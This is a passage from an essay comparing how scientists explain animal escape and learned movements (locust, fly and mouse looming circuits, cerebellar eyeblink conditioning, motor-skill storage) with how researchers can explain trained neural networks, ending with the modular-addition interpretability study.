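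Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues (2002), in *Multiplicative computation in a visual neuron sensitive to looming*, tested this proposal against a model in which the inhibition acts earlier, on the cells that supply the LGMD. They switched inhibition on and off separately at the two places. Inhibition of the LGMD itself mattered most, which suggests that the multiplication takes place inside the neuron. The neuron's firing rate also rose almost exponentially with its voltage, as the proposal requires. Jones and Gabbiani (2012), in *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree of a Collision-Sensitive Neuron*, then located the logarithmic step in the neuron's branches.

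*Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* attributes the neuron's non-linear response to the network of cells that feeds it, rather than to multiplication inside the neuron. Either arrangement could produce the same firing rate, so a formula that fits the rate cannot show which explanation is right. The experiments with inhibition favour multiplication inside the neuron, though they do not rule out a contribution from the network.

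A locust jumps in stages, so the LGMD does not simply set off the jump. Before take-off, the locust tenses the muscles that bend and straighten its legs against each other for about 100 milliseconds, and it takes off when the bending muscles relax. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* reports that Fotowat and Gabbiani matched recordings from the DCMD with high-speed video. The firing rate rose while the locust prepared to jump, peaked while it tensed the opposing muscles, and had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak at take-off. The fall in firing may therefore be as important to the jump as the rise.

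### The fly's fast and slow take-offs

Geneticists can breed fruit flies, unlike locusts, so that light switches on a chosen type of neuron, or so that neurons of that type cannot pass on their signals. Researchers have used these flies to work out how one group of cells distinguishes looming from other motion.

The group consists of about 80 neurons known as LPLC2 cells. They get their input from smaller cells, T4 and T5, which detect moving edges. T4 cells respond to bright edges and T5 cells to dark ones, and each cell prefers one of four directions: up, down, forward or backward. Signals for each direction go to a separate layer of the fly's visual system. An LPLC2 cell has branches in each layer that spread in that layer's preferred direction. In the "up" layer, for instance, they reach upward from the centre of the cell's field of view. Edges that spread outward from that centre therefore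 excite all four sets of branches at once.

This anatomy suggests a detector for objects on a collision course. In 2017 researchers tested this by measuring calcium, which rises when neurons are active, in LPLC2 cells. The cells responded strongly to an expanding dark disc. They did not respond to a shrinking disc, to darkening without movement, or to a pattern moving across the whole field of view, which strongly excites T4 and T5. When bars expanded outward in two directions, the response was greater than the sum of the responses to each direction alone. Inward motion along one axis reduced the response to outward motion along the other, which indicates that something was inhibiting the cells.

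The researchers then activated LPLC2 cells with light. This caused a large, rapid rise in the voltage of the giant fibre, one of a pair of large neurons that carry an escape signal down from the brain. Activating LPLC2 cells can also make a fly jump when nothing is approaching, and flies whose LPLC2 cells could not pass on their signals jumped less often at looming objects. The researchers also activated a type of inhibitory cell that they suspected of suppressing LPLC2. This weakened the LPLC2 response to a single expanding bar but did not significantly change the response to a full looming disc.

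Neuroscience News' *Quick Getaway* (2014) describes two ways a fly can take off, one slow and stable, the other quick but clumsy, and reports that a spike in the giant fibre can override the slow take-off when a threat gets too near. The timing of that single spike determines which take-off the fly uses. It depends on how fast the image of the threat is growing, which the giant fibre receives through a cell type called LC4, and on how large the image is, which it receives through LPLC2. Researchers identified the speed signal by genetically removing the LC4 input and observing which part of the giant fibre's response disappeared. They traced the size signal to LPLC2 in 2019. The giant fibre appears to add the two signals, whereas the locust's neuron produces similar behaviour by multiplying speed by a decreasing function of size.

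Flies can also escape using pathways other than the giant fibre. Fotowat and colleagues (2009) recorded from flies that responded to looming objects by taking off with a more complex and less stereotyped sequence of movements than the giant fibre evokes. The timing of these escapes closely followed the activity of other neurons running down from the brain, which signalled that the object had reached a threshold size. A complete explanation of a given escape must therefore identify which pathway produced it.

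### Wiring diagrams and trained networks

The fly is also the best test of what a full map of connections adds. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Maps released in 2025 extend to the nerve cord, where the giant fibre meets the neurons that drive the legs and wings. Such a map can confirm that LPLC2 cells connect to the giant fibre and show what else they connect to. It does not directly record how strongly a synapse acts at a given moment or how each neuron turns input into pulses.

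Two simulations from 2024 dealt with these gaps in different ways. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the brain the same simple rule for firing and estimated each connection's effect from the number of synapses and the chemical they release. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. They also used it to predict which neurons would set off feeding movements, and checked those predictions by activating the cells in real flies. The model also gave useful predictions about grooming.

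Lappalainen and colleagues simulated 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They fixed the connections to match the wiring data and set the unknown properties of cells and synapses by training the network to detect visual motion. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, and T4 and T5 emerged as its direction detectors. This second simulation includes the cells that provide input to LPLC2, although neither simulation modeled a fly escaping from a looming object. The results suggest that wiring is much more informative when researchers know what task the circuit performs.

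Zhou and colleagues used the task to explain LPLC2 itself. They built small networks whose units, like LPLC2 cells, received signals about motion in four directions, but they let training set the weights on those signals. They trained the networks to predict whether a collision was coming, using examples that included objects that would hit, objects that would miss, retreating objects and scenes in which the observer turned. The training data contained no recordings from a fly.

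Training produced two opposite solutions. In one, outward motion excited the units, as it does in LPLC2, and the units reproduced many of the responses measured in the real cells. In the other, the units responded to inward motion. Both solutions could detect collisions accurately if the network had enough units. The result helps explain why a fly would have cells like LPLC2, because they are a good way to solve the problem. But it doesn't show that they are the only way, and Zhou and colleagues had built part of the fly's anatomy into the network from the start. Someone who knew only the task and a network's accuracy could not have told which solution it used.

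### The mouse's escape threshold

A mouse that sees a dark spot expand overhead will usually run for shelter, as it would from a bird of prey. It does not have to learn this. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, varied the contrast of the spot and found that mice escaped more often and more vigorously from stronger threats. The behaviour fitted a model in which the brain compares the threat with a threshold. In this model, the mouse runs if the threat is above the threshold, and runs harder the further above it is.

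They then looked for the comparison in the midbrain, a region deep beneath the cortex. The medial superior colliculus (mSC) receives sensory information, and the activity of excitatory cells in its deep layers rose and fell with the intensity of the threat. These cells connect to the dorsal periaqueductal grey (dPAG), where excitatory cells were active when the mouse chose to escape. The dPAG cells were much less active when a mouse ran at a similar speed while foraging, so their activity did not merely reflect running.

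The interventions make the case much stronger than recordings alone could.

| What the researchers did | What changed |
|---|---|
| Silenced the mSC with a drug | Mice no longer escaped from the spot |
| Silenced the dPAG with the same drug | Mice froze instead of escaping |
| Silenced the primary visual cortex or the amygdala, a region involved in fear | Mice escaped about as often but less vigorously |
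| Weakened the connection from mSC to dPAG | The spot no longer made mice escape |
| Activated excitatory cells in either region with light | Mice ran as if from a threat |

Silencing the mSC or the dPAG did not slow mice down while they explored, so a general inability to run does not explain the loss of escape. Some of the tests were small. The test of whether weakening the connection would stop escape from a visual threat used only three mice.

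Evans and colleagues propose that the connection itself provides the threshold. The synapses between the two regions are weak and fail most of the time, according to *Fright and flight* (2018), an account from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the neuroscience institute where part of the research took place. A brief or faint threat therefore has little effect on the dPAG. When the threat is strong and lasts, cells in the mSC excite one another and keep firing, and repeated use temporarily strengthens the synapses. Enough of the signal then gets through to start an escape.

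Later research showed that the threshold depends on local inhibition as well as on the weak synapses. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape in mice* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes inhibitory cells in the dPAG that fire constantly and hold back its excitatory cells. Raising or lowering the inhibitory cells' activity when a threat appeared changed how likely the mouse was to escape, while doing so after it had started running changed how long it ran. The timing of incoming signals matters too. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *It's not the wiring that matters. It's the rhythm* (2026) reports simultaneous recordings from the periaqueductal grey and the regions that send it signals, and concludes that rapid bursts of firing trigger an escape.

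Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes recordings of the voltage inside single dPAG cells while mice escaped. The cells were silent while the mice explored, but a very small input was enough to make them fire. Some fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed where it was. When the researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, they found that the number of dPAG cells firing determined whether the mouse ran. They do not yet know how many cells must fire or what sets that number, but they suspect that hunger and surroundings can change it within moments.

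A scientist who knows all this can say which connection a mouse needs to escape and how a fainter spot will change its behaviour, but can often give only a probability that it will run on a particular trial. In the 2018 recordings, a typical dPAG cell that was active during escapes responded on only 28% of trials. The review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* points out that animals often detect a predator without fleeing at once, and that many variables influence whether and when they flee.

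### Monkeys and people

Neuroscientists can't assume that the human brain works like the mouse's in this respect, because even closely related mice differ. Baier and colleagues (2025) compared two species of deer mouse. One tends to run from a looming threat, and the other, which lives in open fields, briefly freezes. The threat activated the superior colliculus in both. In the species that runs, dPAG activity rose with running speed, and activating dPAG cells with light made the animals speed up. In the field-dwelling species, dPAG activity was only weakly related to movement, even when the animals did escape, and activating the cells did not make the animals speed up.

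The best evidence from monkeys concerns a different part of the brain, a small zone of the motor cortex where many neurons respond both to touch on the face or arms and to objects coming near them. In the early 2000s Dylan Cooke and Michael Graziano found that stimulating this zone electrically made monkeys squint, turn the head away and raise an arm, as if to protect themselves. The movements resembled the monkeys' natural reaction to a puff of air on the face. Injecting the zone with a chemical that increased the activity of its neurons made the reaction to an air puff stronger, and injecting one that reduced their activity made it weaker.

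These experiments show that the zone influences defensive movements, but they do not trace the path from the sight of a looming object to the movement. An electric current excites many cells at once, along with fibres passing through the zone, and an air puff is a touch rather than an approaching image. Nobody has identified a monkey counterpart of the LPLC2 cell and followed its signal to the neck muscles.

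Most of the evidence in people is behavioural. King and colleagues (1992) elicited defensive head movements from adults by showing them looming shapes while a task distracted them. The distraction presumably helped because adults watching a display in a laboratory know that nothing will hit them. The experiment did not record from neurons or inactivate any part of the brain. Nashold and colleagues (1969) reported that stimulating the periaqueductal grey in people produced symptoms related to panic. This makes it plausible that the region is involved in escape in humans, but symptoms of panic are very different from ducking.

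A person who waited for a locust's threshold would duck too late to avoid a thrown ball. A ball with a radius of 3.6 cm that travels at 20 m/s has an l/v of 0.0018 seconds and covers 24° of the eye only about 8 milliseconds before contact. A person who needs 0.3 seconds to react and get out of the way must start when the ball covers about 0.7°. With a threshold that low, the person would also duck at distant birds. People could instead use the ratio of the angle to its speed of growth, θ ÷ (dθ/dt), which for small angles nearly equals the time left before contact. They could also use what they saw of the throw. King's experiment did not determine which of these signals triggers a person's head movement.

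Premise 2 of the double-standard argument, that scientists cannot explain the act either, is therefore false for a fly's escape but much closer to true for a person's duck. The reason is largely practical. Researchers traced the insect and mouse circuits by breeding animals with altered neurons, recording inside their brains and disabling selected cells, and they cannot do most of this to a healthy person. Engineers, by contrast, can switch off any unit in an artificial network and run the same input again.

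## Is a learned movement stored in the brain as a skill is stored in network weights?

A mouse runs from a looming shadow without having learned to, but people have to practice to catch a fly ball. That practice must leave a lasting change in their nervous system. If the change resembles what training does to a network's weights, catching and network outputs may be hard to explain for the same reason, which would support premise 4 of the double-standard argument.

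Practice changes the strengths of synapses, as training changes a network's weights. In both cases, a skill depends on a great many strengths or weights, each of which contributes little by itself, and nobody can tell from a list of their values what skill they produce.

The idea that practice strengthens connections between nerve cells is older than the computer. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* quotes an 1894 lecture in which the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that use reinforces existing links between nerve cells and can create new ones. Johansson (2015), in *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism*, credits the economist Friedrich von Hayek with an early version of the analogy with network weights. In a 1920 manuscript, Hayek described memory as a pattern of stronger and weaker synapses spread across a network.

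In the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, small bumps on the branches of the receiving cell. The size of a spine is visible and corresponds roughly to a weight. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, synapses on larger spines produce larger currents. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* describes a 1996 study in which rats trained in acrobatics developed a higher density of synapses in the motor cortex.

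Measuring synapses is still very different from reading a skill from them. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) advertises a Memory Decoding Challenge for scientists to decode a "non-trivial memory" from a static map of synaptic connections.

### The conditioned eyeblink

The best-studied learned movement is a blink, which is much simpler than a catch. A puff of air on the eye makes an animal blink. If a light or tone comes shortly before each puff, the animal eventually blinks at the light or tone alone. It also learns to time the blink so that the eyelid closes just before the puff is due, for delays between signal and puff ranging from 100 milliseconds to several seconds.

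*The little brain and the seahorse* reports that every variant of eyeblink conditioning requires an intact cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain. The standard variant, in which the light stays on until the puff, needs only the cerebellum and the brainstem, according to *Role of cerebellar cortex in associative learning and memory in guinea pigs*.

The circuit works as follows.

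1. Signals from the light arrive along mossy fibres and excite small neurons called granule cells.
2. The axons of the granule cells, called parallel fibres, form synapses on Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellar cortex. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* puts the number of these inputs at about 200,000 per Purkinje cell.
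3. Purkinje cells fire even when there is no stimulus, and their firing inhibits neurons in the cerebellar nuclei.
4. Signals from the air puff take a different route, through a part of the brainstem called the inferior olive. Its axons, the climbing fibres, trigger an unusually powerful response in Purkinje cells, called a complex spike.
5. After training, the light makes the Purkinje cells that control the eyelid pause. The pause releases the cerebellar nuclei from inhibition, and they send out the signal that closes the eye.

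Jirenhed, Bengtsson and Hesslow (2007), in *Acquisition, extinction, and reacquisition of a cerebellar cortical memory trace*, recorded from single Purkinje cells for up to 16 hours to see how the pause changed during learning, extinction (when the response fades because the puffs have stopped) and relearning. They used decerebrate animals, in which the cerebrum no longer communicates with the brainstem. For this movement, scientists therefore know which cells to record from and how learning changes their activity.

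### The cerebellum as a set of adjustable weights

The Marr-Albus-Ito theory explains the pause as a change in weights. It takes its name from James Albus, Masao Ito and David Marr, who proposed it years before his three levels of analysis. In the theory, a Purkinje cell works much like a perceptron, with the strengths of its parallel-fibre synapses as the weights. The climbing fibre supplies an error signal. When it fires, the parallel-fibre synapses that are active at about that time become weaker. In simplified form,

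firing rate = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

change in wᵢ = −step size × xᵢ × c

where xᵢ is the activity of parallel fibre i, wᵢ is the strength of its synapse, b is the cell's background firing rate and c is the climbing-fibre signal.

This is closely related to how engineers train a network. Suppose that the error is half the square of the difference between the cell's firing rate and a target rate. The change in error per unit change in wᵢ is then

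(firing rate − target rate) × xᵢ

If c equals the difference between the actual and target rates, the theory's rule is the same as gradient descent on a single unit.

The theory also has to explain the timing, and the usual explanation is that granule cells respond to the light at different moments. In a simple example, five groups of parallel fibres fire one after another for 100 milliseconds each, starting when the light comes on, and the puff arrives at 450 milliseconds. Each group at first adds 40 pulses per second to a background of 50, so the cell fires at 90. Only the fifth group is active when the puff arrives. With a target of 50 and a step size of 0.1, each pairing removes a tenth of what that group still contributes. After 20 pairings, the group adds about 5 pulses per second. The cell now fires at 90 for the first 400 milliseconds, then drops to about 55 shortly before the puff.

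*A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum* describes a more realistic simulation. The model Purkinje cell at first fired steadily at 94 pulses per second. As the stimulus was repeatedly paired with an error signal 500 milliseconds after it began, the cell fired less, particularly around the time of that signal.

### Testing the error signal

The training program calculates a network's error, whereas researchers have to show that climbing fibres provide the error in the cerebellum. One rival hypothesis is that the instruction comes from changes in the Purkinje cells' ordinary firing, which often accompany a corrective movement such as the reflex blink.

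Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, separated these possibilities in mice. They inserted a light-sensitive protein into climbing fibres so that a laser could activate them, and paired a visible light with the laser instead of an air puff. The laser alone caused little or no blinking, but over several days the mice began to blink at the visible light. Their blinks also came later when the researchers lengthened the interval between the light and the laser from 300 to 500 milliseconds. An artificial error signal was therefore enough for the mice to learn a correctly timed movement.

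Silencing the climbing fibres at the right moment completely blocked learning. In some mice, the light-sensitive protein slightly reduced the probability of complex spikes even with the laser off, and these mice did not learn from ordinary air puffs either. Stimulating Purkinje cells directly could also produce learning, but the timing of the learned blink depended on when the stimulation started, not on when it made the mouse blink.

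This strongly supports the theory's account of eyeblink conditioning, but climbing fibres may not guide the learning of every movement that involves the cerebellum. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* examined the reflex that moves the eyes to compensate for head movements. Its analysis suggested that climbing-fibre signals contribute when an animal learns to strengthen the reflex but not when it learns to weaken it.

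### A timer inside the cell

The explanation of timing is more doubtful. It requires different parallel fibres to be active at different moments, so that learning can weaken the ones active just before the puff. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, removed this pattern by directly stimulating ferrets' parallel fibres. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time. Blocking nearby inhibitory neurons did not eliminate the timed response either.

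In the example with five groups, direct stimulation would make them all fire together. Training would weaken them all equally, and the cell's firing would drop as soon as the groups became active. Nothing in the equations could delay the drop until 400 milliseconds. Johansson and his colleagues concluded that the timing mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell.

Johansson and Hesslow (2014), in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*, describe a test that makes it unlikely that the cell times its response by a simple build-up of some substance. They trained cells with an interval of 150 milliseconds and then varied the input. Eight pulses over 17.5 milliseconds produced the same response as 81 pulses over 800 milliseconds. The input seems to start a process that runs by itself, which they compare to a kitchen timer.

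Johansson and Hesslow suggest that the cell contains several kinds of "timer unit", perhaps proteins, each with its own delay, and that learning selects a combination to match the interval. A few kinds would be enough, just as three types of cone cell are enough for the whole visible spectrum. This would explain why a cell trained on two alternating intervals can pause twice. But the units are hypothetical, and Johansson and Hesslow do not say which molecules they might be. Johansson later reported that the receptor mGluR7 triggers the timed response and that a family of potassium channels produces much of it, but how the cell records the interval is still unknown.

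Some researchers still accept the network explanation. Silva and colleagues, for example, write that timing probably results from linking complex spikes to the parallel fibres active at a certain moment. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* argues instead that the Purkinje cell itself stores the duration. The ferret experiments show that a cell can learn an interval without a timed pattern in its input, but it may still use such a pattern when there is one. Some patients with cerebellar degeneration can still learn to blink after a 1,000-millisecond interval, so other parts of the brain may help with timing.

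If the timer is inside the cell, the analogy with weights fails, and knowing the strength of all 200,000 synapses on a Purkinje cell might not be enough to tell when it would pause. An ordinary artificial network has no such store beyond its weights, constants and arithmetic. Other evidence suggests that synaptic strength may not be the brain's only store. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites studies of sea slugs and of cells in the mammalian hippocampus in which long-term memory did not always require lasting changes in synaptic strength.

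### Erasing a skill with light

Experiments on the neocortex support the analogy more directly. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) trained mice to stay on a rotating rod after introducing a protein into neurons in their motor cortex. The protein collects in spines that have recently formed or grown, and makes them shrink when blue light activates it. *Multi-Scale Understanding of NMDA Receptor Function in Schizophrenia* reports that the protein labelled 70–80% of the strengthened spines.

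Shrinking these spines disrupted what the mice had learned. The experiment worked immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later, according to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues suggest that the spines labelled on the second day had grown spontaneously and were therefore unrelated to the skill. Medical Xpress (2015) describes another control in which mice learned two skills. Shrinking the spines associated with the first skill made the mice forget only that skill.

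UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* quotes the researchers as saying that the labelled spines were in 10–20% of neurons, with about 100 in each. This fits the claim that a skill depends on many small connection strengths. The experiment resembles reversing the latest changes to some of a network's weights and finding that the network has lost an ability.

But the researchers erased the memory by targeting recently grown spines, without knowing what any of them contributed to balancing on the rod. The result shows that these spines mattered to the skill soon after training, but it does not explain how they produced the movements.

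### A skill that survives without the motor cortex

Another experiment from the same year seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) rewarded rats for pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats needed 10,000 to 15,000 attempts to master this, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Each rat developed its own sequence of movements to fill the gap, such as scratching the wall.

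The researchers then destroyed the rats' motor cortex. On their first day back, the rats performed their sequences just as before. Other rats, which lost their motor cortex before training, never mastered the task after many months of practice. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, suggested that the motor cortex trains older structures deeper in the brain, which can later perform the skill alone.

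This contradicts the idea that a skill always stays in the synapses of the motor cortex, but it doesn't rule out storage in synapses elsewhere. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) looked for the memory in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The striatum receives signals from the motor cortex and from the thalamus, a relay region near the centre of the brain. The researchers silenced some of the neurons that connect to the striatum.

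| Neurons silenced | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From motor cortex to striatum | Before training | Rats did not learn the task |
| From motor cortex to striatum | After training | No effect on performance |
| From thalamus to striatum | After training | Rats lost their learned movements and could not relearn the task |

Wolff and colleagues also used a drug that reverses the strengthening of excitatory synapses, and in the striatum it disrupted the skill. They conclude that synaptic changes there are an essential part of the memory. The drug probably affects more than one enzyme, so it is less selective than the light used on spines. Still, the evidence suggests that adjustable synapses store the lever skill, in a different part of the brain than scientists had expected.

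Other movements continue to need the cortex. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals trained to reach for a food pellet could neither start nor complete the reach properly when researchers switched off the cortex with light. The paper suggests that the lever task differs because it requires a learned interval, whereas reaching requires an exact position in space. One unusual rat in the lever experiment made precise movements towards the lever, and its performance fell after it lost its motor cortex. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, compared rats that had practised one sequence heavily with rats that had to be more flexible, and found that the role of the motor cortex depends on how much flexibility the task demands.

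The amount of practice also matters. In mice trained for months on a front-leg task, inactivating the motor cortex impaired the movement in the early and middle stages of training but not in the late stage. Similarly, Muellbacher and colleagues (2002) found that interfering with the motor cortex in people disrupted a newly learned skill soon after practice but not later. Differences in practice may reconcile the two experiments of 2015. Hayashi-Takagi's mice lost spines within a day of training, whereas the rats had practised thousands of times before losing their motor cortex.

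Nobody has done these experiments on people catching balls. Catching requires the hand to reach an exact position, and every throw is different, so it is presumably more like reaching for a pellet than the lever task. To explain a catch, researchers would have to identify where the skill is stored in that particular fielder's brain, and the answer might change as he improves. A trained network has the same weights in the same places every time it runs, though researchers may still have to find out which ones matter for a given skill.

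### Different learning rules, and no exact backpropagation

Engineers usually apply one learning rule to all the weights in a network, but a neuron's synapses can follow different rules. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) observed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. The neurons they studied have two sets of branches: apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, and basal dendrites, which surround the cell body.

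Apical synapses tended to strengthen when they were active together with nearby synapses, while basal synapses tended to strengthen when they were active as the cell fired. When the researchers stopped the cells from firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical synapses were unaffected. A single neuron therefore used at least two learning rules at once. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, have since compared the outermost apical branches and cell bodies of deeper neurons in mice learning a movement, and report that the two carry distinct information about the movement.

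These findings bear on the credit assignment problem, as UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* calls it. A synapse is affected only by what happens near it, but the right change to the synapse depends on how that change affects the whole animal's behaviour. Artificial networks solve this problem with backpropagation, which calculates each weight's correction by working backwards from the output. According to Quanta Magazine, backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience.

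A chain of two connections shows why it is hard to imagine in a brain. Let x be the input, w the first weight and v the second:

output = v × f(w × x)

The change in error per unit change in w is then

(change in error per unit change in output) × v × f′(w × x) × x

where f′ is the slope of f. The correction to w depends on v, a weight further along the chain. A computer can look up v in its memory. Scientists know of no way for a synapse to receive the exact strengths of all the later synapses that its signal will pass through. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, therefore consider exact backpropagation implausible in the brain, though some approximation remains possible. Purkinje cells largely avoid the problem because climbing fibres bring an error signal straight to them.

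The brain's lack of backpropagation has little bearing on why a fielder ran forward or why a network gave a particular answer. A weight's effect depends on its value, regardless of the learning rule that produced it. Two networks with identical weights will give identical outputs even if their engineers trained them in different ways. The learning rule matters more for explaining how an ability developed, which is the kind of explanation Lillicrap and Kording favour.

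It can also influence which solution a system reaches. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that this influence is usually small in the brain. They argue that a few simple facts, for instance that firing rates can't be negative and that firing uses energy, do more to determine the brain's procedures than learning rules or the details of dendrites. They cite the Marr-Albus-Ito theory as a success for models that leave out most of the biology, but admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". If the timer in the Purkinje cell is real, such a model would have to include it.

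### Inborn wiring and continual change

An animal is born with working circuits, unlike a network with random starting weights. Blinking at a puff of air is inborn, and conditioning only gives the blink a new trigger. Similarly, a person may flinch from a looming object without practice, and may also learn to flinch at a golfer's warning shout.

Inborn wiring makes brains easier to explain in one respect. Fruit flies all have the same types of motion-detecting cell, so what researchers learn from one fly applies to others. Learned solutions vary more. Each rat in the lever experiment had its own routine, just as the collision-detecting networks learned two opposite solutions. A general theory of catching may therefore explain what skilled fielders have in common but not what is peculiar to each.

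Brains also keep changing after a skill is learned. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, studied this with a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded neural activity into the movement of a device. Learning a new task changed the neural activity that subjects used for a familiar one, without making them worse at it. The same performance can therefore come from different neural activity, and a precise account of the activity before the new learning may no longer be accurate afterward.

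A network's weights usually stay fixed in use, so if a bank keeps them and the applicant's data, an engineer can still investigate the decision a year later. Scientists cannot investigate last season's catch in the same way, because the fielder's brain has changed since then.

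## How far can researchers explain what a trained network did?

An engineer studying a decision a network made last year can do things no neuroscientist can do to a living brain. She can read every weight and every activation (a unit's output on a particular input). She can run the same input again and get the same numbers. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but she can switch that off. She can change one unit, see how the output changes, and restore the unit exactly. She can also copy the network and try something different on each copy.

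Gradients give researchers a further advantage. Training uses them to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the same method shows how a small change in any weight, unit or part of the input would alter the output. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, it outputs 0.5. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, because that weight multiplies an input of 3. The calculation is reliable only for small changes. Based on the gradient, lowering the first weight by 0.3 should lower the output by 0.9, but the output falls by only 0.5 because it can't go below zero.

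The table compares this access with what researchers had in the experiments on flies and mice.

| | In a trained network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the connections | The file contains every weight | The fly's wiring diagram shows synapses, but not how strongly each one acts at a given moment |
| Recording activity | Every unit, for any input | Hundreds of neurons at once in a mouse |
| Repeating an event | The same input gives the same activations | A typical escape cell in a mouse responded on 28% of trials |
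| Switching off a part | Any unit, which the engineer can then restore | Mostly groups of cells, using drugs, light or special breeding |
| Calculating the effect of every small change | Gradients | No equivalent |
| Copying the whole | Any number of identical copies | No equivalent |

Only someone who has the network's weights can do all this, so a person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot. But premise 3 of the double-standard argument is that nobody can explain why a trained network gave a particular output, and for the network's owner, that seems like it should be false.

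### Why access is not enough

The difficulty is interpreting the numbers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the units of a language model activate in unpredictable patterns that do not match human concepts. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units.

Suppose that two units have to represent three concepts, in a part of the network where activations can be negative. The network can give each concept its own pair of activations:

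A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit can detect A by taking the first unit's activation and turning negative values into 0. It outputs 1 when A is present and 0 when B or C is. This works well as long as two concepts rarely occur together. But someone who studies the first unit alone will find that it responds to all three concepts, and will struggle to say what it is for.

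Researchers can switch off units one at a time, but if the output gets worse, they learn only that the unit contributed something, not what it contributed. Some units can also stand in for each other, so the output barely changes until both are off, and a network with only 512 units has 130,816 pairs to test. Access to a network lets researchers test a proposed explanation quickly and thoroughly, but they still have to come up with the explanation themselves.

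### A network that learned clock arithmetic

The best-known complete explanation of a trained network is of a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12. Their main network used 113 numbers instead of 12. It was a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots. Transformers combine ordinary layers of units with attention, which moves information from one position in the input to another.

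There are 12,769 possible sums with 113 numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got almost all the others right too, so it must have learned more than a list of answers.

The researchers found that the network places numbers on circles. It gives a score to every possible answer c and outputs the one with the highest score. For the sum a + b on a clock with p numbers, the score is approximately a total of terms of the form

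cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then either zero or p.

If p is 12 and k is 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, as on an ordinary clock. Here are some of the scores for 8 + 7.

| Possible answer c | 8 + 7 − c | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
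| 2 | 13 | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.87 |
| 3 | 12 | 360° | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 330° | 0.87 |
| 6 | 9 | 270° | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 180° | −1 |

The answer 3 has the highest score, so that is the output.

The network reaches these scores by multiplying coordinates. The number 8 is at 240°, which has a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 7 is at 210°, which has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. Two formulas from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

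cos(240° + 210°) = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1, allowing for rounding

A point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°, the position of the number 3. The last step compares this point with the position of every possible answer.

One circle would not be reliable with 113 numbers. If k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998, so a small inaccuracy could make the wrong answer score higher. The trained network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the answer next to it would score about −2.

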